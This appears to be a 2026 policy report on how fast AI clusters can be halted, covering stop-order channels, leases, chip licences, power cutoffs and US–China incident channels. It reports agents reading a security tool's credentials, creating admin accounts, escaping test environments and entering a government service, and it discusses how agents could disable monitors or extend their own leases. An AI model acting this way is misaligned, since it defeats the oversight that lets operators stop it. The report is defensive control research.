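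|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2025 | 45 min | 6 h 21 min | 26 min | 8 h 42 min |
| Google, June 2025 | 2 min or less | About 23 min | About 15 min | Up to 2 h 40 min in the slowest region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 53 min | 6 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 min | 21 min | 1 min | 25 min |

In all four cases, finding a fix after the alarm took longer than rolling it out. The November outage was especially confusing because the system produced a new file every five minutes, and some of the files were good. The network kept recovering and failing again, which Cloudflare at first took for an attack. Its public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence.

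Google and Cloudflare had to find out what was broken before they could restore their services, but an operator halting an AI cluster only needs to know which cluster to halt. The rollout times are therefore more relevant to a shutdown than the totals. They suggest that an order can take from one minute to about half an hour to reach machines around the world, depending on how well staff have prepared the means of sending it.

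The slow recoveries are more relevant to restarting a cluster than to halting one. In June, so many copies of Google's program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and engineers had to slow the restarts. AI clusters could have the same problem when thousands of machines load a model at the same time. An operator who expects a slow and difficult restart may also hesitate to order a halt.

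The May outage suggests that the control plane could delay an emergency shutdown. Machines that couldn't finish shutting down formed a backlog, which slowed other commands to create, change or delete virtual machines in two regions. Typical delays rose from seconds to minutes, and the longest from minutes to hours. Google Cloud notes that virtual machines that were already running carried on normally. In an AI emergency, agents would therefore keep working while the commands to stop them waited in a queue.

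Staff can also lose the tools they need to respond. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice in June because the outage had disabled its status page. Cloudflare secures its internal systems with its own products, so a failure of its network can lock out its engineers. Before the outages, only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it in April 2026 with more than 200 staff.

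Cloudflare now also releases most configuration changes in stages, as planned, and its new system automatically reverses any that seem to cause trouble. If an operator sent a stop order through a system like this, the first machines to receive it would stop responding, and the system could mistake that for a fault and reverse the order. A stop order therefore needs a separate route without automatic reversal.

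An accident at Google in February 2026 came closer to shutting off an AI service. A faulty change disrupted a safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models rely on, and customers using many of the models got errors. The disruption lasted 1 hour and 58 minutes. The case suggests that an operator could cut customers off from a whole family of models by shutting off one shared service. It doesn't show how quickly that would work, because the outage was only partial and Google hasn't published how fast the errors spread.

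### When no alarm sounds

Most of these outages set off alarms within minutes because they produced so many errors. An agent, however, can do serious damage without causing any machine to malfunction. Monitors missed some harmful behaviour in Anthropic's tests, so operators may not know to use a fast switch until well after the damage has begun.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attacks, and the operator can halt the cluster ten minutes after an alarm. Cutting the delay to two minutes would limit the damage from the attacks the monitor catches, but not from the other 20%. Improving the monitor to catch 90% would halve the number of missed attacks. The usual way to catch more is to make the monitor more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms, each of which could interrupt the work of 100,000 machines. For a weak alarm, closing the cluster's outside connections is a less disruptive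 first step.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the case for switching AI off assumes that people identify the danger in time, that it is confined to components they can reach, and that stopping it doesn't create a greater hazard. Halting a cluster quickly helps only if these assumptions hold. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but much harder to stop one that has spread to personal computers.

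Operators can supplement their own monitors with warnings from companies under attack. Such a company may notice the attack before the operator does, as Hugging Face did in July, and could alert the operator if it knew whom to call.

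## What communication lines does a stop order need?

A stop order may have to pass through several organisations before it reaches a machine. Developers often rent their clusters from cloud providers, and a government that wants a model stopped usually has to go through the model's developer. At each handover, the message may not arrive, or the receiver may not trust it enough to act. Measures that fix one problem tend to make the other worse.

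### From the alarm to the machines

Suppose that at 03:00 on a Sunday, a developer's agents start breaking into hospital networks from a cluster the developer rents. The order to stop them may have to cross four communication links.

| Link | What travels over it | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor to duty officer | An alarm, with the evidence | The officer is asleep, or has seen too many false alarms |
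| Government to developer | A warning, a request or a legal order | The official has no number for anyone who can act, or the developer disputes the order |
| Developer to cloud provider | A request to stop certain accounts and jobs | The provider can't tell the developer's staff from an intruder with their login |
| Provider to cluster | A command that machines carry out | The control plane is overloaded or unreachable |

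On the first link, the alarm should continue until a person acknowledges it. If the duty officer doesn't answer within, for example, two minutes, the system should call a second officer. The monitor should also send a regular "all is well" signal to a separate machine, which raises its own alarm if the signals stop. Otherwise, if an agent disabled the monitor, the duty officer would hear nothing and could assume there was nothing to report. OpenAI's agents came close to disabling a monitor in July, when they read the credentials of the security tool that had reported them.

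A stop order may not involve the government, but if it does, the form of the government's message can affect how quickly the company acts. In June, Anthropic withdrew its two models only after receiving a written directive, which came more than four hours after the government's telephone call. A call gets attention quickly, but a company that disagrees or doubts who is calling will want a document. Officials could avoid much of this delay by preparing the document in advance and sending a signed order by a separate route within minutes of the call.

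Companies also need to reach one another. ControlAI estimates that a developer who noticed a serious problem in another company's system could need hours, days or longer to find the right people and persuade them to shut it down. A contact point at each company would save the time spent finding them, but the developer would still have to persuade them. The contact should be a role rather than a named person, with someone on shift at all hours, at least two ways to reach them, and permission to begin a shutdown without first contacting an executive.

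The person on shift also has to understand the problem. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments hold the authority to manage a national crisis. An official with the power to order a stop may not know which model to name, so it would help to pair the official on each shift with an engineer who does.

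The developer can usually cancel its own jobs on a rented cluster, but it needs the cloud provider when its controls have failed or the agents have taken them over. In that case, the provider can't treat the developer's login as proof of who is asking. The administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in July might have looked genuine to a provider. The provider should call back on a number it already has, and accept only stop orders authenticated with keys that the developer registered beforehand and keeps off its own network.

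### What the order has to contain

An order that leaves out a detail costs time, because the receiver has to ask for it or guess. At 03:14, the developer in the example might send its cloud provider this message:

| Part | In the example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The duty officer and a second approver, identified by their keys | The provider has nobody to verify |
| Authority | The emergency clause in the hosting contract | The provider waits for its lawyers |
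| Target | Two accounts, and every job under them at one site | The provider stops too little, or stops another customer's work |
| Action | Close outside connections, block new jobs, cancel running jobs after 30 seconds | The provider suspends work that needed a shutdown, or erases evidence |
| Order number | A number that the sender never reuses | Machines carry out a second copy as a new order |
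| Time limit | Issued 03:14, expires 03:24 | An attacker can send a recorded copy months later |
| Acknowledgement | Receipt within 10 seconds, a count of running machines every minute, a list of stragglers at 03:20 | The developer doesn't know whether to try another route |

A stop order has to identify its target in terms the receiver can use. A provider may not know which models its customers run, so it could not act on an order to stop "the model behind the attack". The developer has to translate the model's name into accounts, job numbers and sites, which takes far less time with an up-to-date inventory.

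The expiry time limits how long the provider may accept the order, not how long the stop lasts. If the stop lapsed at 03:24, the agents would restart ten minutes after the order. The cluster should stay halted until a separate, signed order releases it.

A receipt shows only that the message arrived, so the developer needs a second report once the jobs have ended.

### Easy to send, hard to forge

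The provider can check who sent an order by its digital signature, the same kind that web agents use to sign their requests. Each officer carries a private key on a small device. The signature covers the whole order, so it no longer matches if someone changes even one character, such as a letter in the target's name.

A signature doesn't show that an order is new. An attacker could record a genuine signed order during a drill and send it again a week later. The order number and expiry time together prevent this replay attack, because the provider refuses any order that has expired or whose number it has already seen. It has to remember each number only until that order expires. The method depends on the provider's clock. If the clock runs more than ten minutes fast, the provider will reject a genuine order on arrival, so its refusal should include the reason and the time on its clock.

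Requiring two people to approve an order guards against a stolen key, and against one officer who is mistaken, malicious or under threat. But each extra approval makes it more likely that nobody can send the order in time. Suppose five officers hold keys. Each has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, and a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining any given key during a year. If all these events are independent, the choice looks like this:

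| Approvals required | Chance that enough officers answer in time | Chance in a year that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring two of the five officers to approve a stop order, instead of one, makes forgery about fifty times less likely. It raises the chance that too few officers answer only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,200. Requiring all five would make forgery almost impossible, but the order would fail two times in five.

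The independence assumption is optimistic for both phone failures and key theft. A fault at one phone company could cut off all five officers, and a single break-in could expose every key if the developer stored them together. The officers should therefore use different phone networks and keep their devices in different places. A second approver adds little protection against error if both approvers rely on the same misleading alarm.

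The number of approvals can vary with the action. A forged order to cancel every job on a large cluster could destroy tens of thousands of GPU-hours of training and cut off customers, which would make it attractive to an extortionist. Closing outside connections and blocking new jobs does less damage and is easier to reverse, so one officer could reasonably do that alone while looking for a second to approve the rest. The order to restart needs the strictest check, because it is rarely urgent and a forged one would undo the stop in the middle of the emergency. (Which officials should have the power to give these orders is a legal question, which a later section takes up.)

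### What Facebook's engineers could not reach

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, explained the cause in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021).

During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links Facebook's data centres. The command accidentally disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

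A safety feature then spread the damage. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into internet addresses, stop advertising their location when they can't reach the data centres, because this usually means their connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, they all did this at once. The servers were still working, but the rest of the internet could no longer find them.

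The engineers couldn't use their normal remote access because the data centres' networks were down. Many of their internal diagnostic tools depended on DNS and had failed too. The out-of-band network, which the company kept for such emergencies, was also down, and Janardhan doesn't explain why.

Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. This took extra time because the company had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to alter, even for someone standing next to it. Janardhan thought the tradeoff was worthwhile, since strong security helps every day and outages like this are rare. That is reasonable for a social network, but less so for a kill switch, because people may need physical access while the harm is still growing.

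A cluster that lost contact like this could carry on working. Its agents could not reach outside victims, but a training run that needed only its own building could continue while nobody could send it a stop order. An operator therefore needs at least one route that shares nothing important with the main network, such as DNS, a login system, a fibre-optic cable or a cloud provider. Staff could use a satellite link, a mobile connection from another company or a leased line to reach a small controller in each building. They should also keep the telephone numbers on paper.

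The simplest option is to have someone inside the data centre with the authority and tools to disconnect it. That person still needs a way to check that a caller is genuine, such as a code from a sealed envelope.

Operators should send an order over every route at once, instead of waiting for the first to fail. This is safe because each order is numbered, and a machine that has already obeyed order 417 ignores a second copy. Staff should test these routes with the main network switched off. Facebook had for years run drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but Janardhan says it had never simulated losing the entire backbone.

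### Commands and leases

A stop command depends on a working channel at the worst possible moment, whereas a lease stops the machines when the channel fails.

| What happens | With a stop command | With a lease |
|---|---|---|
| Someone cuts the channel | Dangerous machines keep running | Machines stop when the lease expires |
| Someone forges a message | Healthy machines stop | Dangerous machines keep running |
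| The sender's system breaks down | Healthy machines carry on | Healthy machines stop |
| The operator decides to stop | The order can arrive within seconds | The machines run until the lease expires |

Suppose each machine has a five-minute lease and tries to renew it every minute. A successful renewal at 12:00:00 allows it to run until 12:05:00. If the operator ends renewals one second later, the machine keeps working for almost the full five minutes. If the operator ends them at 12:00:59, just before the next attempt, the wait is about four minutes. The longest delay is:

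five minutes + clock error + shutdown time

If the clock is two seconds slow and programs need 30 seconds to exit, the last work ends at 12:05:32. The machine should measure the lease with a counter that only moves forwards, because an agent that could set the clock back could extend its own permission. The program that enforces the lease also has to run where the agent can't change it. One option is to build the check into the chip, as the next section explains.

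The renewal attempts come at 12:01, 12:02, 12:03, 12:04 and just before 12:05, so a healthy machine stops by accident only if all five fail. If each attempt fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 billion

This is small even for a large cluster. If 100,000 machines each try to renew once a minute, they make about 53 billion attempts a year, so about five machines a year would stop needlessly.

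But real failures aren't independent. If the renewal service goes down for more than five minutes, every attempt fails and all 100,000 machines stop. A longer lease avoids this but delays a deliberate stop. The next table shows what would happen if the renewal service went down for as long as each of three real outages.

| Length of lease | Cloudflare, December 2025 (25 min) | Google, June 2025 (up to 2 h 40 min) | Facebook, October 2021 (about 6 h) |
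|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 30 minutes | Keeps running | Stops | Stops |
| 3 hours | Keeps running | Keeps running | Stops |
| 7 hours | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running |

A lease long enough to survive all three outages would let a dangerous system run for up to seven hours after the operator withdrew permission. A short lease is better, with several renewal services on separate networks, any of which can renew it. But the operator then has to switch off every service to stop the machines, and anyone who steals the key to one service can keep the machines running.

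Nor does a lease improve detection. Renewals are normally automatic, so agents that nobody has noticed will have theirs renewed on time.

The two methods work best together. The operator sends a stop command because it is fast, and also stops renewing the leases, so that any machine the command didn't reach stops when its lease runs out a few minutes later. A short lease makes most sense for risky work that can tolerate a false stop, such as tests of a model's hacking ability. For a service that customers such as hospitals depend on, an operator could reasonably choose a longer lease and rely more on the command.

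### What the United States and China have agreed

The hospitals in the example might be in another country, and its government might notice the attack before the developer does. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work.

The agreement followed a summit in Beijing in May, where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to restart official talks on AI. The two governments had held none since May 2024, according to Xiao. On 20 September, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* calls the plan a joint proposal.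 It says the alerts could cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and actions by one side's autonomous systems that the other might mistake for an attack.

The public commitment is much shorter. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House said the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's State Council used almost the same words but kept the term AI; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also confirms the agreement. The matching statements are good evidence that both governments accepted the idea. But neither appears to have published a signed agreement, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026)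 points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

The US and Chinese governments plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but it is between their armed forces and separate from the AI channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A military working group on crisis communications met for the first time on 2 and 3 November. The US side gave no details of any specific agreements, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

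By mid-November, Bessent was saying that the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of AI talks. Neither government appears to have announced an outcome by early December.

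Bessent is the only source for another understanding from Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The reported agreement concerns decisions to use force, not the shutdown of a runaway system.

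In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called for an "AI red phone" and a narrow definition of a genuine security threat. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings modelled on the two countries' talks about military encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. Xiao would start with designated emergency contacts at the relevant agencies and build from there. This seems the most practical first step, because it needs no treaty and would establish whom to call.

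### Why a hotline cannot stop a machine

The usual model for such a channel is the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the two governments set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It carried typed messages instead of speech, which gave each side time to translate and think before replying. The two governments used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, and ControlAI notes that operators still send a test message every hour.

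China and the United States have had less success. They announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, American calls went unanswered in 1999, after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after two military aircraft collided near Hainan Island. A defence link followed in 2008, but calls on it require 48 hours' notice, and China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Crisis Group, which studies conflict prevention, suggests that one difficulty is that the two countries want different things from risk reduction. Better equipment won't help when a government chooses not to answer. Regular test calls would at least show that the line works and that someone is at the other end.

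A hotline alone can't stop the cluster, even if someone answers at once. Suppose the hospitals are in China and the cluster is in the United States. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American addresses, and their government sends a warning over the hotline. US officials have to judge whether the warning is true, find out which company rents those machines, and contact the developer before the stop order can go through the cloud provider to the cluster. The hotline carries only the warning, and every later step needs its own line inside the United States.

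The message also lacks the authority that a valid stop order needs. A Chinese official has no power over an American cluster, and neither government is likely to give the other a switch that could shut down its AI industry. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said after the September summit that China wanted to stop American progress and that his country would not be "putting on brakes". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Officials with these views might suspect that a warning was a trick to halt their country's best cluster. The warning should therefore include evidence that the other side can check, such as the addresses, the times and a sample of the traffic.

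ControlAI goes further and proposes an international kill switch. A leader with evidence that systems above a certain level of computing power were catastrophically dangerous would tell other leaders, and every country would shut down its own systems near that level. No state would control another's machines, but the plan works only if each government can already halt its own clusters quickly and believes the evidence. ControlAI would test the switch by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for anyone who didn't comply.

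A channel for talking can still help prevent retaliation. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice of an incident, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A prompt message that the agents are not acting on government orders and that their operator is stopping them could prevent an outcome much worse than the original intrusion. Lawfare similarly argues that countries need ways to respond to and contain AI incidents as well as prevent them.

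A line between two capitals also doesn't help other countries. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The victim in such a case needs a direct line to the developer. A shared directory of staffed contact points at developers and cloud providers, open to any organisation under attack, would probably save more time than another hotline between presidents.

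## Can the stop be built into chips or the power supply?

Operators can already stop a data centre by cutting its power, provided they cut off the batteries and generators too. A stop could also be built into AI chips by making them need a renewable licence to keep working, but nobody appears to sell such chips, and they are unlikely to be common before the 2030s. Both stops work below the software, so an agent that has taken over the scheduler can't simply cancel them. A chip licence would also work against an owner who refuses to stop.

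### How a licensed chip would work

The best-known proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS was mainly concerned about smuggling. US export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but a smuggled chip still works once it arrives. CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware (its built-in, low-level software) was valid and up to date. Where the rules required an operating licence, it would also check the licence. If either check failed, it would block the chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

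Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a much more detailed design:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and its locked circuits refuse to work.
2. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes this to the organisation that issues licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key, which it keeps in secure storage away from the chip.
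4. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. An old licence fails because it has the wrong nonce.
5. A valid licence adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
6. Each operation subtracts one. At zero the circuits stop until another licence arrives.

The chip holds only the public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret to steal. Petrie would repeat the whole check in thousands of "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling something simple but essential, such as addition. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

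This is a lease, as described in the previous section, but it counts work instead of time. An allowance that lasts one day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed, so an owner who expected to be refused a new licence could stretch the last one. A timer would prevent this, but only if the owner couldn't slow it down.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection. Refusing to renew one would therefore be far too slow against agents that are breaking into a hospital, but it could be very useful for keeping a cluster halted. The allowance returns to zero at power-on, so after a brief power cut nobody could restart the chips without the issuer's approval.

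*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions severely slowing a chip when its licence runs out, as an alternative to stopping it completely. This would be gentler on an owner whose renewal was late, but an agent could keep running slowly on the chip.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to use licences as a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" for training. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget of calculations, and could refuse to renew it when a training run threatened to pass an agreed size. The licence could arrive on a physical storage device, so the method would work in a data centre with no internet connection. They acknowledge that a developer could evade the limit by splitting a large run into many smaller ones.

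A simple licence also can't distinguish one job from another. If a hospital's image analysis and a dangerous model share a chip, refusing the licence stops both. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future work.

### What companies have shipped

Several existing products have some of the parts of a chip licence, which makes it easy to overstate how close the full mechanism is.

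| Mechanism | What it can do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks on current chips | Detect or refuse unauthorised low-level software | Shipped |
| Intel On Demand | Unlock extra features on some server processors | Shipped |
| NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence | Help owners verify their chips' identity and location | Shipped, on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| NVIDIA Sentry | Stop an agent and control its path to the model | Launched, for supported hardware only |
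| Licence enforced by firmware | Stop or slow a chip when its allowance runs out | Proposed |
| Licence enforced by dedicated circuits | The same, with much better protection against tampering | Proposed, and needs new chips |

NVIDIA's Sentry, announced in September 2026, comes closest to a hardware kill switch for agents. The announcement was partly a response to reports of agents escaping their test environments, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's reference design, agents run on ordinary processors and can reach their model only through the BlueField-4.

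One part of Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the customer's rules. Another reads the memory of the agent's environment for signs that the agent or an intruder has changed something. If an agent tries to cross its boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it. NVIDIA (2026) advertises containment in milliseconds, which is plausible for quarantining and stopping the agent but doesn't include the time needed to recognise an attack.

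Unlike an ordinary gateway, Sentry monitors an agent from a processor that the agent wouldn't control even if it took over its whole server. But Sentry doesn't license or disable the GPUs, and the model can go on serving other agents. It also protects only systems that a customer has built around the supported hardware, so it can't stop an agent that moves to an ordinary server elsewhere.

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software, is even less useful for stopping AI chips. NVIDIA first described it as an optional service that could read data from GPUs but not change their settings. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. This may help to find smuggled chips, but someone still has to switch them off in person.

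The US Congress is also focusing on location. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the act becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that a House committee passed also tells the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study could cover licences, but the known provisions don't require an off-switch. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

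Actual chip licences have made much less progress. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could build the necessary security in 18 months to four years. More than two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still classed counters that reliably measure a chip's work as ideas without a working prototype. It cites the same development time and adds four years for the chips to become widespread. By that estimate, if the companies started now, the chips would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

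A firmware licence could arrive sooner, because manufacturers could send it to existing chips as an update. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of less than a year. The H100 already has counters that record how many calculations it performs, but engineers designed them to find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access them.

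### The case for a chip licence, and against it

A chip licence is most useful when whoever holds the chips won't cooperate. A thief or smuggler won't carry out a stop order, and may keep the chips somewhere no order can reach, so Petrie chose a design that stops when it receives no signal. CNAS notes that a small group of allied countries controls the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a few governments could put the mechanism in all of them.

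NVIDIA, whose cooperation would matter most, opposes building kill switches into chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because one flaw could disable an enormous number of machines. NVIDIA's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI clusters. NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws.

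China's internet regulator alleged that NVIDIA's chips contained kill switches and tracking, and most of the suspicion fell on the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. NVIDIA denied the allegation. The accusation shows how hard it would be to sell a chip with a real off-switch to a country that didn't control the keys.

NVIDIA's objection is strongest against a secret switch that works without the owner's knowledge. CNAS instead proposes an open licensing system, mainly for data-centre AI chips, that would not affect most scanners and game consoles. A second CNAS report (2024) cites the security module in Apple's iPhones, which blocks unauthorised software but also protects the owner's privacy. NVIDIA's own Sentry shows that the company doesn't object to using separate hardware to stop AI when the customer holds the controls.

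That still leaves the danger of concentrating power in whoever issues the licences. Petrie's remedy is to divide the signing power among several independent parties. This works differently from the approvals needed for a stop order, because here the signatures allow the chips to keep running:

| Signatures needed to renew | Keys a thief needs to keep chips running | Holders who must refuse in order to stop them |
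|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against theft, but lets any one holder shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Three of five is a reasonable compromise if the holders are independent. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. Losing the keys is as serious as having them stolen, since without backups the chips would stop permanently.

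Physical tampering is harder to rule out. An attacker can use a focused beam of charged particles to cut or add connections inside a chip, or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. Petrie argues that the features on modern chips are too small for most such tools, and that nobody could make thousands of precise edits on each of 10,000 chips. He designed the system mainly to resist a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. A government would be harder to stop, particularly one that can influence how a factory makes the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the security problems of on-chip checks severe and unsolved, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against attackers with a state's resources as an open challenge.

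Ansari proposes chips that show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of chips that nobody can break. This would work where inspectors can visit, but not for a cluster that nobody has found.

Chip tampering matters less in the main emergency this design is meant for, when the operator wants to stop its own agents. Agents running on a server can't easily alter its chips with a particle beam. But they could take over the system that requests licences, and the chips would stay on if the issuer approved every request automatically. The issuer therefore needs staff and systems separate from the operator's, and a way to learn quickly that something is wrong.

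Even without an attacker, a faulty security block could stop a healthy chip, and fitting thousands of blocks into a crowded layout makes the chip harder to design. The nonces add up to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which the owner of an isolated data centre may not want to release because someone could hide stolen information in it. Buyers would need proof that the factory had built the published design, which might come from taking apart a random sample of chips. A large quantum computer could also break Petrie's main signature method, so he would include some blocks that use other methods.

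### Why pulling one plug may not be enough

Electricity usually reaches an AI chip through a substation, main switchgear, batteries, a distribution unit and the server's own power supply. Generators connect at the switchgear. An operator can cut the power at several points along this route.

| Where to cut | What stops | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The server's management controller | One machine | It needs a working network and login |
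| A remotely switched power strip | One rack | The servers may have a second strip |
| Breakers between the batteries and the servers | One hall or more | Staff may need to open breakers on two separate feeds |
| The utility feed | At first, perhaps nothing | Batteries and generators take over |

Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the utility feed fails. The batteries usually last for minutes, long enough for the generators to start, and the generators can run as long as they have fuel. In Google's London outage, the servers stopped only because the generators never started. Some AI sites also have their own gas turbines and may need almost no power from the utility.

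*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines an emergency shutdown as unplugging both the primary and the backup supply. The fastest way to shut down a single hall is to open the breakers between the batteries and the servers, which cuts the servers off from every upstream power source. To shut down a whole site, staff should first block the generators from starting, then open those breakers, then disconnect the utility. If they disconnect the utility first, the site's automatic equipment will treat the shutdown as a power failure and try to keep the servers running.

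Somebody also has to keep the power off, because many servers restart automatically when electricity returns. Technicians working on dangerous machinery padlock its switch in the off position, and the same precaution would work for a breaker that feeds a suspect cluster.

Turning off the cooling would stop the chips too, but less predictably. In a 120-kilowatt rack with 100 litres of cooling water, the water would warm by about 17°C a minute if the pumps kept running but nothing removed the heat. The chips would slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage, but not all at once, and the heat may harm other equipment. The cooling should therefore stay on until the servers are off.

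*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of these buildings, so that nobody has to choose between stopping a model and keeping an emergency call service online. It also says outsiders could confirm a shutdown by measuring the site's power use, if they know what generators it has. Thermal imaging might also work. Such checks would help a government that doesn't trust the operator's report.

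Cutting the electricity to a whole region is much more drastic. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, places it in the most severe of three classes of response, for cases where the alternative could be human extinction. A blackout would affect food supplies and people on life support, and he warns that a contained system may have left dormant copies that could restart when the power returned. A switch at the data centre avoids most of this harm, which is a good reason to install and test one before anybody has to consider shutting down the regional grid.

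### What happens when 1,000 megawatts disappears

Power stations have to match demand on the grid from moment to moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce too much, spin faster and raise the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz in North America. Voltage near the customer can also rise.

An accident in Northern Virginia tested this on 10 July 2024. A faulty lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line caused six short disturbances in 82 seconds, according to an incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Protective systems in nearby data centres counted the disturbances and switched the buildings to backup power. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once, although the utility hadn't disconnected any of it.

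The frequency rose only to about 60.05 hertz because the grid covering the eastern half of the continent is so large. Voltage also rose, and operators had to disconnect equipment that normally supports it. The data centres didn't reconnect automatically, so staff had to reconnect them by hand. The most important detail for a kill switch is that the data centres had moved to backup power, so the grid's loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand didn't mean the computers had stopped.

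Engineers can estimate the first effect of a sudden cut with a simple formula:

initial rise in frequency per second = 60 × lost load ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning generators)

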